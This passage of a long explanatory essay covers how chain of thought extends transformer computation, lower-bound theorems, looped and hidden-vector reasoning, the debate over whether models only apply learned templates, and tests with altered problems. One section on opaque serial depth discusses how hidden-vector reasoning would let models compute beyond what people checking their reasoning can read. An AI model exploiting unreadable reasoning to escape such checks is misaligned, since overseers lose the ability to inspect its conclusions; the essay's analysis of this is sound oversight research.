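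Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, construct transformers that are closer to real models. These use ordinary attention and round their numbers, but their depth and width grow with the logarithm of the longest computation they must handle. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of about 10³⁸ tokens. Rounding can break the earlier constructions on short texts, even with 32 bits.

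They also studied models that stop now and then, summarize their work and continue from the summary alone. How much text such a model must read at once then depends on how much memory the computation needs, not on how long it takes. For example, a Sudoku solver may try thousands of dead ends but has to remember only the current grid and the choices that led to it. When Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate such a search, the ones that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard Sudokus. Models of the same size that kept everything in one long chain failed beyond a certain length. Making them larger helped, but raising their numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

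### When a chain can't be shorter

The theorems so far show that a certain number of steps is enough. Proving that fewer would not be enough for a transformer is much harder, and *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that there are few known results of this kind.

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved how many tokens transformers with hard attention must write, at minimum, to solve certain problems. For computing parity, multiplying two numbers or finding a median, the minimum is proportional to the length of the input. For following paths through a network without loops, it is proportional to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. Known methods come within a logarithmic factor of these minimums.

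The restriction to hard attention matters because a soft-attention transformer with suitable weights can compute parity in a single pass. But Amiri and colleagues point out that trained transformers seem to need written steps for parity and multiplication, so the stricter hard-attention model may describe them better than the TC0 theorem does.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that, however long a chain already is, lengthening it enough lets transformers solve more problems. For every ε > 0, transformers can solve some problems with r(n)^(1+ε) tokens that they cannot solve with r(n) tokens, or any fixed multiple of r(n). For example, they can solve some problems with n^1.01 tokens but not with 1,000n.

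Their proof begins with a weaker result. A Turing machine can do in about t³ steps whatever a transformer does with t tokens, if t is at least n. By a 1965 theorem, Turing machines can solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t³, and a transformer can imitate t⁹ steps with t⁹ tokens. So a transformer can solve more problems with t⁹ tokens than with t. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues suppose that some small increase, say from n tokens to n^1.1, adds nothing. By attaching meaningless symbols to the inputs, they show that going on to n^1.2 would then add nothing either, and neither would any later increase, which contradicts the weaker result.

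This result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, unlike the claim that one pass can't track five cups. But it shares most of Merrill and Sabharwal's idealizations and covers only chains at least as long as the input. It also doesn't show that any familiar problem needs the additional steps.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives upper limits on how accurate any transformer can be without the content of its chain. If a chain raises accuracy above this limit, no shallow computation could have produced it, even approximately. The longer the problem, the more steps in such a chain have to depend on earlier ones. This is true even if nobody can read the chain or if it misdescribes what the model is doing.

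In the paper's experiments, small transformers learned tasks like the cup puzzle and, with their chains, answered correctly every time at every length. When the researchers erased the chains, accuracy fell to chance. Open-weight reasoning models given the same problem in words also fell back to the baseline without a chain, and a chain of limited length helped them less as the problem grew.

### Predicting a cellular automaton

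A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A rule determines each cell's next value from its present value and those of its neighbours. *Beyond Memorization* (Rodkin, Orel and colleagues, 2026) used rows of 20 cells and rules that depend on a cell and its two nearest neighbours on each side. Those five cells can form 32 patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules.

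The researchers showed small transformers ten successive rows and trained them to predict a later one. The training set had 950,000 examples and the test set had 100,000, and no rule appeared in both. The models had to infer the rule from the ten rows and then apply it one to four times without writing down the rows in between.

A model with four layers predicted the whole next row correctly 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 40% for two rows ahead and to below 25% for three or four. Adding layers improved predictions three rows ahead until the model had about 12, but predictions four rows ahead stayed poor even with 16 layers. Making the model wider barely helped.

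In an earlier version of the paper, Rodkin, Orel and colleagues (2025) gave the model the rule along with the rows as a control, so the model only had to apply the rule. One-step accuracy was nearly perfect, but accuracy for two or more steps was no better than when the model had to find the rule itself. Applying the rule repeatedly was therefore difficult in itself.

The researchers then took a model that could already predict one row ahead and trained it further by reinforcement learning. They let it write any intermediate tokens and rewarded it only for how much of the final row was correct. This model learned to predict three rows ahead, but not four. When they instead trained a model to write out every intermediate row, it got more than 90% right at every distance up to four.

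Reading the intermediate rows back caused the improvement, rather than the additional training data. The researchers also trained models to output all the rows at once, without reading any of them back. These models had the same correct rows to learn from but showed no improvement.

The TC0 theorem doesn't explain these failures, because the rows and the number of steps were fixed, and some constant-depth circuit exists for four steps. The experiment shows that small models learn to chain a rule far more easily in text than inside their layers, though Rodkin and colleagues caution that this may not carry over directly to large models.

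They did test some large models from 2025 on a version in words, in which friends around a table raise or lower their hands according to a hidden rule. With seven friends and a rule that involved only immediate neighbours, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 72% right one round ahead and 69% four rounds ahead, so the number of steps made little difference to a model that could write them out. (Another model extracted the answers from the text and was only about 80% accurate, so a perfect player would have scored about 80%.) But with 20 friends and rules that also involved more distant neighbours, no model reached 10%, even one round ahead.

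### Which questions benefit?

If chain of thought works by adding serial depth, it should help most with problems that have many dependent steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested this on three models from 2024. Each model answered the same questions twice, once immediately and once after up to 2,048 tokens of working. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with working.

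| Test | Qwen 2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen 2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

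Writing out steps raised scores by 54 to 68 percentage points on mathematics, and by 0 to about 5 on the two tests of mostly factual knowledge. The pattern within one test is better evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing different subjects. Without written steps, the largest model solved 54% of the school problems that needed one calculation and 7% of those that needed seven or more. With them, it solved 98% and 93%. Only 14 problems were in the longest group, but accuracy on competition problems also fell without written steps, from 46% to 15%, and again fell little with them.

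The theory behind the study is much weaker than these numbers. Kurtulush classes the mathematics tests as "P-complete", a term for families of problems whose size can grow without limit, but the school problems take two to eight steps. The theorem that inspired the study guarantees failure only for prompts so long that the number of tokens has more than 10³⁴ digits, as the paper states. The labels for what each test requires were also unreliable. When another language model labelled the questions independently, agreement was 0.293, against a target of 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

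The small gains on factual questions have other possible explanations. The models may have seen the questions in training, and at 95% accuracy there is little room to improve. The programming results don't fit the theory well either. The smallest model lost 29 points when it explained its approach first, and the paper doesn't explain why. In the "immediate" condition, the models could write 256 tokens of code, which may itself serve as intermediate steps.

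A more basic problem is that a chain of thought gives a model both more dependent steps and more total computation, and the study can't show which one helped. Filler tokens can separate the two because they add computation without adding dependent steps.

### Depth without readable text

Filler dots add positions, but the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they carry no results back to the first layer. This is why padded transformers stay within TC0, and it is consistent with the small gain Greenblatt found with filler.

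Opaque serial depth, a measure defined by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, makes it easier to compare fillers with other ways of adding computation. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable point, such as a written token, and the next. The length is the number of basic operations, each on at most two numbers, along the longest path. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because one can add two pairs at the same time and then add their sums. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

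The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 27 billion weights, has a calculated depth of at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. This comes to 11,662 at the longest input the model accepts. Doubling the number of tokens by adding filler raises this limit by only 20. These figures are upper limits because a more efficient circuit might do the same computation in fewer steps, and a trained model may use only part of the available depth.

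Adding layers increases depth directly. If the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer can track the cups or find paths through a network in a single pass. A chain of thought of logarithmic length can't do either, if the usual conjectures are true. But engineers have to choose the number of layers before they know how long the problems will be. A looped transformer avoids this by running the same layers over the whole text as many times as a problem requires, passing its internal lists from one round to the next.

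Xu and Sato (2026) compared loops with written steps in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. The number of loops a problem needs depends on the depth of the circuit that solves it, while in their construction the number of written steps depends on the circuit's size. For example, with 1,024 cup swaps, a model that combined them in pairs and wrote down every result would write 1,023 rearrangements. A looped model could combine all the pairs in a round at once and finish in 10 loops.

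More generally, they showed that transformers with on the order of (log n)^k loops solve exactly the problems in TC^k, which is TC0 with the depth allowed to grow as (log n)^k. The same number of written steps can't take a model beyond TC^(k−1). However, the looped model may need larger internal lists to hold the results of many gates at once. It also recomputes every position in every loop, whereas a model that writes out steps computes only the new position at each step.

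Another design, called Coconut (chain of continuous thought), produces one "thought" after another without converting them into words. It feeds the final internal list back into the first layer in place of a token. Each step can then pass on thousands of bits instead of about 17, which can let the model follow several possibilities at once. Xu and Sato prove the same result for Coconut as for loops.

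Written chains have their own advantage because their tokens can be chosen at random. By sampling many chains, a model can estimate how many solutions a problem has, such as how many ways a map can be coloured, in some cases where an exact count would take far too long. Xu and Sato show that, under standard conjectures, loops and hidden vectors can't match this, but they only consider versions of those designs that use no randomness.

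Trained models have so far gained only part of the benefit expected from looping. In the cellular-automaton experiments, Rodkin and colleagues let a four-layer transformer repeat its layers a variable number of times, up to four. This improved predictions two rows ahead but not three or four, so it helped much less than writing the rows out. On tasks like the cup puzzle, the same technique usually reduced the number of layers the model needed, though longer lists still required more layers. Rodkin and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Zhu and others that looping makes a model's weights two to three times as efficient. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still described methods that use hidden vectors as "proposals".

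If these designs do catch on, models could carry out much longer computations that people cannot read. When a model reasons in hidden vectors, its opaque serial depth grows in proportion to the number of thoughts, so 100 thoughts would raise the limit for the largest Gemma 3 model to more than a million steps. A recurrent network's depth grows with the number of tokens it reads, and a memory that stores unreadable vectors from one conversation to the next removes the limit altogether. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as a reason to avoid such designs, because people checking how a model reaches its conclusions can read a chain of thought but not a vector. Measuring opaque serial depth depends on a judgement about what counts as readable, which has no agreed definition.

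### What training has to find

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore do long computations if it writes out the steps. But the theorems about chain of thought concern weights that mathematicians choose by hand. They also assume that the model writes every token correctly, whereas small errors can accumulate over a long chain.

Better assumptions narrow the gap between what transformers can express and what they can learn, but don't close it. Brösamle and Eckstein used rounded transformers to predict which changes would help on Sudoku, but they say their result for systems with finitely many states still overestimates what training achieves. Written steps can also help when the obstacle is training rather than depth, as with parity. If the model writes a running total of "odd" or "even" after each bit, it has to learn only how one bit changes the total.

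How a model learns to write its steps also matters. In the cellular-automaton experiments, the four-layer transformer could predict four rows ahead if its training included the rows in between, so suitable weights existed. Reinforcement learning did not find suitable weights for a network of the same size that was free to write steps but was rewarded only for the final row.

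## What is the claim that models only apply learned templates?

Many sceptics accept that a transformer can carry out long computations if it writes out the steps, but they doubt that training has taught models to work problems out. They think a model matches each new problem to one whose solution was in its training data, then fills in the details.

Thane Ruthenis (2025), who works on the theory of AI agents, observes in *A Bear Case* that people who can do one task can usually do another that closely resembles it, but a language model may be excellent at one and very bad at the other. Suppose every possible problem is a point on a map, with similar problems close together. Ruthenis thinks a model is competent only at problems whose solutions were in its training data and at those immediately around them, rather than across whole regions of the map, such as algebra. He grants that models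 generalize a little, but says people overestimate how much because they don't know what the data contains.

He argues that newer models just have "bigger sets of templates", which makes them useful for slightly more tasks. They still fail at long projects, because the situation eventually becomes too complicated to describe with the templates they started with.

Ruthenis adapted the map from Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents. Kambhampati similarly describes what language models do as "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored, a model reconstructs something like it. In *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, the programmer Jeremy Howard applies this kind of argument to a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) that a language model wrote in the programming language Rust. Its makers considered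 the compiler independent of earlier ones, but Howard replies that the training data contained those earlier compilers many times over. He calls the result "compositional creativity at most".

Lunt, who also made the argument about 96 layers, distinguishes shallow from deep thinking. Shallow thinking is recall and straightforward processing of information, including arithmetic of any complexity. Deep thinking happens when the unconscious mind makes a new and useful connection, as in a clever joke or a scientific breakthrough. Lunt believes models have become much better at shallow thinking but not at deep thinking. He says even olympiad problems require no deep thinking from a model trained on millions of broadly similar ones. He also suggests that models store general ideas piecemeal. A model might learn that correlation isn't causation once for psychology and again for software testing,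 without learning the general principle.

A milder version of the claim uses two terms from psychology: crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to cope with new problems. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* treats these as two ends of one scale and puts language models towards the crystallized end, but rejects the idea that the models are mere parrots. The essay also mentions some evidence against the hypothesis. Models have become much better at chess since 2023, although the number of chess games in their training data probably changed little.

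In a survey of the philosophical debate, Millière (2026) traces disputes about "shallow pattern matching" to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Part of the dispute about templates is easier to settle, because "template" has at least three meanings, which lead to different predictions.

### Answers, procedures and steps

A baker makes 12 trays of 15 rolls, sells 130 rolls and packs the rest into bags of 10. How many bags does she fill? She makes 180 rolls, has 50 left and fills 5 bags.

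In the narrowest sense, a template is a stored answer with slots for the details. The training data might have contained the same problem about a florist with 12 boxes of 15 tulips. The model would then replace the tulips with rolls and copy the answer, 5. If the baker sold 120 rolls instead of 130, the model would still answer 5, although the correct answer is now 6 bags.

A template could also be a stored procedure with slots for the numbers, in this case (a × b − c)/d. The model multiplies the trays by the rolls on each tray, subtracts the rolls sold and divides by the size of a bag. This works for any numbers. But if the baker burns two of her trays before she sells anything, the model answers 5 again, because the formula has no slot for burnt trays. The correct answer is 2 bags, since she has 150 good rolls and 20 are left after the sale.

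In the most permissive sense, a model has a stock of steps it can combine freely, such as removing spoiled items, multiplying containers by their contents, and dividing a total into groups. The burnt trays then require only one more subtraction at the start. The model fails only if it picks the wrong steps or lacks one it needs. For example, if the baker sells 135 rolls, 45 are left, and a model that has never learned to handle remainders might answer 4.5 bags.

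Ruthenis doesn't settle on one of these. His map fits stored answers if the area around each point is tiny, and stored procedures if it is larger. If the area around one sum includes every other sum, the model can simply add. In comments under his essay, he describes a model's representation of a problem as an overlap of many learned templates, which is closer to combining steps.

### What a thousand steps can do

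A model that has learned 1,000 whole procedures but can't combine them can solve 1,000 kinds of problem. If it has instead learned 1,000 steps and can chain any five of them, it has 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, possible sequences.

Most of these sequences would be nonsense, such as dividing the rolls among bags before finding out how many rolls there are. Even if only one in a billion made sense, the model would have a million usable procedures, and most of them might never have appeared in its training data. Chains of ten steps give 10³⁰ sequences.

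A finite stock of steps doesn't usefully limit how many problems a model can solve. The simple rules of a Turing machine are enough to run any program. If the steps are that simple, every computer "only applies stored steps", and so does a mathematician who writes out a formal proof.

The count doesn't show that a model can find the right sequence. A model that chose steps at random would produce a particular five-step sequence once in 10¹⁵ attempts on average, while one that could narrow each choice to two sensible options would have only 32 sequences to try. If we grant that models can combine steps, the open question is how well they select them.

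A commenter on Ruthenis's essay argued that training can teach this. Since a chain of thought can in principle carry out any computation, the commenter reasoned, training a reasoning model amounts to searching for programs, and the patterns of human reasoning in its training text give the search a good starting point. In another exchange, Ruthenis said he expects such a search to fail on very hard problems, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct chain only if the model produces one. If a model is bad at choosing which parts of a difficult proof to attempt, it might need a million attempts, each a million tokens long, to succeed once.

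This argument is about how much training models need, and it is weaker if developers can start with easy problems and gradually make them longer. Ruthenis predicts that this approach will also stop working at some length. He says each model so far has had a fixed "reasoning horizon" that developers have needed more training to extend, whereas he had expected reasoning models to learn one compact method that would let them reason productively for as long as necessary.

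### What models take from their training data

In principle, we can tell whether a model relies on stored answers or on procedures by looking at which training documents affect its output. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights.

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. Since that would be far too expensive for millions of documents, the researchers estimated the effect with a formula from statistics:

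influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. Training on the document moves the weights in the direction −∇L(x, θ), and moving them in the direction ∇f(θ) would make the model's answer more probable. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises when the weights change. The influence is large and positive if training on the document makes that answer much more probable.

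The researchers calculated this for 5 million documents sampled from the training data, about 2.5 billion tokens. For each model, they used 40 factual questions, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, and 40 easy mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The researchers chose tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time.

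For factual questions, the models often relied on documents that contained the answer. Among the 500 most influential documents for each question, the researchers found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found it only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even though they counted intermediate results spread over several documents. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, a search did find some of these intermediate results elsewhere in the sample, in documents outside the top 500.

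For mathematics, many of the most influential documents showed how to do the calculation. The top 100 documents included code or formulas for finding a slope on 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and on all 20 with the larger one. One document was a short JavaScript function that takes two points and returns the equation of the line through them.

Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others with different numbers. The researchers mostly didn't find this pattern among control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, or between different mathematical tasks. We would expect these results if the models had learned a separate procedure for each task. The study can't show whether the models could combine parts of those procedures, because every question called for a familiar procedure.

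The sample contained only a small part of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, since many of the intermediate results were in the sample but had little influence. It would also be odd for a model to need rare documents to multiply small numbers. But they don't claim that models never retrieve memorized solutions, and their method doesn't measure the effects of fine-tuning or influence on the attention part of each layer. The study also predates the spread of reasoning models, so it shows what ordinary training on text contributes, without the reinforcement learning that now follows it.

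Researchers can also study this by controlling the training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) first trained transformers on sequences generated by explicit algorithms, then fine-tuned them on other tasks. Specific types of procedural data improved particular algorithmic skills. The models therefore learned something from the procedures that they could use on other tasks, but what they learned depended on which procedures were in the training data.

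### Do human experts do anything else?

People also rely heavily on learned procedures. Lunt thinks 90% of human cognition is "glorified autocomplete". His example is an experienced mechanic who can tell what is wrong with an engine from its clicking noise but can't explain how. Someone who solves the baker's problem uses multiplication and division methods she learned at school. If applying learned procedures isn't reasoning, most people aren't reasoning most of the time.

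Sceptics can reply that somebody had to invent those procedures, and that people can still form new ones. Ruthenis contrasts a language model's overlapping templates with a compact representation a person builds from first principles. In Lunt's view, forming new connections is what deep thinking does.

This reply works well against a model that has only stored answers or whole procedures, but less well against one that can combine steps, because people often build new methods from old ones. A child who can subtract and count can invent a form of division by taking away 10 rolls at a time and counting the bags. To rule this out for models, sceptics would have to show that some inventions require more than combining known steps. Lunt's distinction doesn't help much, because he defines deep thinking by the unconscious process that produces an idea, and we can't easily tell from an idea whether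 it required that process.

People have a clear advantage over language models because they remember what they invent. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a new method it works out in its chain of thought is lost once that text is gone, unless someone saves it or trains the model on it. A commenter on the essay about crystallized intelligence pointed out that this makes fluid intelligence much more important, because the model has to solve the same new problem again each time.

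### What each version predicts

| | Stored answers | Stored procedures | Steps combined freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altered problems** | New numbers cause failure | New numbers are fine, but an additional or rearranged step causes failure | Failure only if the change misleads the model's choice of steps or requires one it lacks |
| **Longer problems** | Failure unless the longer version was also in the training data | Success if the procedure repeats itself, as column addition does; otherwise failure | Gradual decline, as there are more chances to choose wrongly |
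| **Further training** | Improvement only on the problems practised | Improvement on problems of the same kind | Improvement wherever the same steps are useful |
| **Unsolved problems** | No solutions, unless one was already in the training data unnoticed | Solutions only where a known method happens to fit | New solutions from new combinations, but none that need a wholly new kind of step |

Solving the baker's problem with new numbers therefore refutes the claim about stored answers but not the others. The claim that models freely combine steps is much harder to refute, because it is consistent with success in nearly every row. Working this way is a serious limitation only if models turn out to be bad at choosing steps.

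*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* suggests some tests of this ability. One is a "trap" game in which the usual rules of thumb backfire, such as a version of chess where controlling the centre of the board is bad. Another is to make a model forget a principle and see whether the model can work it out again. The author adds that people often fall into such traps too, and need time to get used to new situations, so it isn't clear what a fair comparison would be.

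Sceptics also have to say in advance which problems models will fail to solve. Otherwise, they can explain any success by assuming the training data contained something similar, and any failure by assuming it didn't.

Ruthenis and Lunt both wrote down forecasts. In March 2025, Ruthenis gave his overall picture a probability of about 80%. He predicted that GPT-5 would be a smaller improvement on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had been on GPT-4. He expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable at certain fixed tasks, but he thought they would fail at other tasks and wouldn't generalize much to fields where answers are hard to check. Reports of innovations by AI would prove misleading or cherry-picked. In the 2030s, language models would be widely used tools, and artificial general intelligence would have to come from a different approach.

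In the comments, he added some forecasts for the end of 2025. One was that no model would competently play a game like Pokémon using only what it had learned from text, mathematics and programming. Another was that no model would consistently suggest useful and non-obvious directions for his own research. He was 95% confident of these if his overall picture was right, and 80% confident in that picture, which comes to 76%.

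Lunt predicts that by the end of 2027, people will widely acknowledge that language models are reaching a plateau. He thinks models at that point will still make mistakes that a five-year-old would never make, and will produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident. But he also expects that by then AI will beat a wide variety of video games it hasn't played before, so he allows for more transfer than Ruthenis does. He calls these forecasts guesses, based on his experience of programming with the models.

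The essay on crystallized intelligence predicts that models will become very good at programming and mathematics without similar progress elsewhere, but it gives only about a 20% chance that weak fluid intelligence will seriously slow AI down.

Ruthenis made an exception for mathematics. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2025, but he didn't think this would mean much. He didn't expect longer chains of thought to lead to mathematics being "solved", but wrote that if it were, his other predictions might be invalid.

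His essay doesn't define "solved", but his comments suggest what would impress him. He said that checking a proof of a precisely stated conjecture is easy, but that there is no such check for whether a conjecture is useful or a subproblem is worth working on. He therefore doubted that models trained on checkable answers would learn to come up with useful conjectures. When a reader asked what would change his mind, his list included a model scoring well on the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

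## What happens when a familiar problem is altered?

Someone who can solve a word problem about a baker should be able to solve it when the baker becomes a florist. Researchers test whether models can do the same by making changes that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the names or numbers or adding an irrelevant sentence, and checking whether accuracy holds. Other tests change a rule, for example by asking for a sum in base 9, and state the new rule in the prompt. A model that has only stored answers or fixed procedures should do much worse on the altered problems.

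The table adapts an example from Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple that sceptics often cite.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | 190 |
| New names and numbers | Mia picks 31 plums on Friday, 45 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does she have? | 138 |
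| Irrelevant sentence | The plain problem, with the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small | 190 |

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both answered 185 to the version with the small kiwis, because they subtracted five.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school math problems, and turned them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 new problems. They also made a set of problems with irrelevant sentences added. They tested 25 models, each with eight worked examples in the prompt, and had them write out their steps. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models.

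| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range of scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models try to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason formally.

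The scores for new names and numbers only weakly support that conclusion. A model with only stored answers would get almost none of the new problems right, but GPT-4o's score fell by only a tenth of a percentage point. Even the smaller drops may be partly noise. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, point out that 50 versions of one hard problem are all likely to be hard, so 5,000 problems from 100 templates carry much less information than 5,000 unrelated ones. They reran the test on 20 of the models, all with public weights, using a statistical method that lets each template have its own difficulty, and found a significant change in only 8.

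They also found that the new problems contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of four other styles of worked example. A non-significant drop can still be real, especially with only 100 templates, but these results don't support a sweeping claim about language models. An appendix to the Apple paper accepts that the paper's results would not be significant under different statistical assumptions, but rejects those assumptions.

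Kurtulush, whose comparison of immediate and worked answers is described earlier, also tested the same three 2024 models on the new versions. Their scores fell by an average of 1.4 points when they wrote out their steps and 4.3 points when they answered immediately. So the drop was already small for the better models in 2024, leaving them little room to improve.

*GSM-Agent* (2025) made GSM8K problems harder by having models search for the facts they need. OpenAI's o3 solved 68% and GPT-5 67%. We can't judge from these scores how the models handle altered problems, because a model that reasons well can still fail if it doesn't find a number it needs.

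### Irrelevant sentences

The irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy far more, and the loss was hard to reverse. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same problem into the prompt, all without the irrelevant sentence. Some weaker models improved a lot, but others barely changed.

In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and we are also told that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. A percentage in a school problem usually calls for a calculation, so we would expect this kind of mistake from a model that matches phrases to operations.

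Other problems in the set are less clear. One asks how much more 10 loaves at $9 cost than 10 muffins at $3, if the buyer plans to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins. The answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. They misinterpreted the question, but their arithmetic was correct. Someone who assumes that every sentence in a school problem has a purpose might make the same mistake.

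No one seems to have published a rerun of these problems on the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence comes from logic puzzles with irrelevant rules. In *QMFOL* (2026), adding 20 such rules lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 99.7% to 98.8%. The added rules hurt GPT-5.4 much less when it could work through the problem in text. Its accuracy fell from 98.1% to 96.4% when it reasoned at length, and from 68.1% to 54.7% with its reasoning switched off.

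Results vary more among smaller models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) hid a four-step deduction among irrelevant rules. Most of the open-weight models coped with 32 irrelevant rules. With 128, some still answered every question correctly, while others fell to 80%. Even a reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, dropped to 65% with 64 rules. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested reasoning about causes and found that irrelevant text and other changes hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro but did affect a smaller model in the same family.

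Longer and messier distractions still lower models' scores. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added unrelated material to tests of mathematics, science, tool use and other skills. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score fell by 7.6% with random documents and by 19.3% with random chat history. Newer models may do better, but ignoring one remark about small kiwis is clearly easier than ignoring pages of unrelated chat.

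### Adding in base 9

Addition in base 9 works like ordinary column addition, except that the largest digit is 8 and a carry is worth nine instead of ten. So 35 + 48 is 84, because five plus eight is thirteen, which is one nine and four left over.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four models of the time on eleven tasks, each with a familiar version and a "counterfactual" version that changed a rule. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. To check that it had understood the instruction, the researchers also asked it which number comes next in base 9, such as the number after 38. GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the drop.

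GPT-4 did better in base 16 (74.0%) and base 8 (60.2%), which programmers often use, than in base 11 (56.5%). Its accuracy seems to have depended on how common a base was in its training text. But even its 38.6% in base 9 is far more than guessing would give, and with 16 worked examples in the prompt, that rose to 88.4%. The examples didn't change the model's weights, so they must have helped it use abilities it already had. Wu and colleagues noted that the improvement was levelling off, and they doubted that more examples would close the gap with base 10.

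Accuracy also dropped on the other tasks. GPT-4 correctly worked out what 73.5% of short programs would do, but only 24.8% when the language counted list positions from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy on logic problems fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the researchers rewrote the premises to contradict common sense.

In one task, models had to give the positions of objects on a map whose compass directions had been turned by 180 degrees. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 9%, while that of PaLM-2, a Google model that was weaker on most of the other tasks, rose from 84% to 91%. Both models passed a check that they understood the new directions. The difference can't be explained by a general inability of language models to follow changed rules. Wu and colleagues conclude that models do some reasoning and some reciting, although the paper's title presents the two as alternatives.

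All these scores predate reasoning models, so they don't show how well a current model adds in base 9. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses the same five bases, including base 10, in a newer set of tests. Comparable measurements exist for planning puzzles from 2024 onwards.

### Planning with disguised words

In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules and solutions but uses different words, so "pick up" might become "attack". The prompt states what each action requires and changes, so a solver doesn't need to know that the puzzle is about blocks.

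*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) used 600 ordinary and 600 disguised problems with three to five blocks. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), earlier models had solved at most a few percent of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. A conventional planning program solved them all in about a quarter of a second each. On a puzzle about transporting packages, o1-preview solved 94% of the ordinary problems and 52% of the disguised ones.

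The gap has since narrowed a great deal on harder problems. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, then replaced every meaningful name with a random string. The models couldn't use tools, and a program checked each plan. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

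| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
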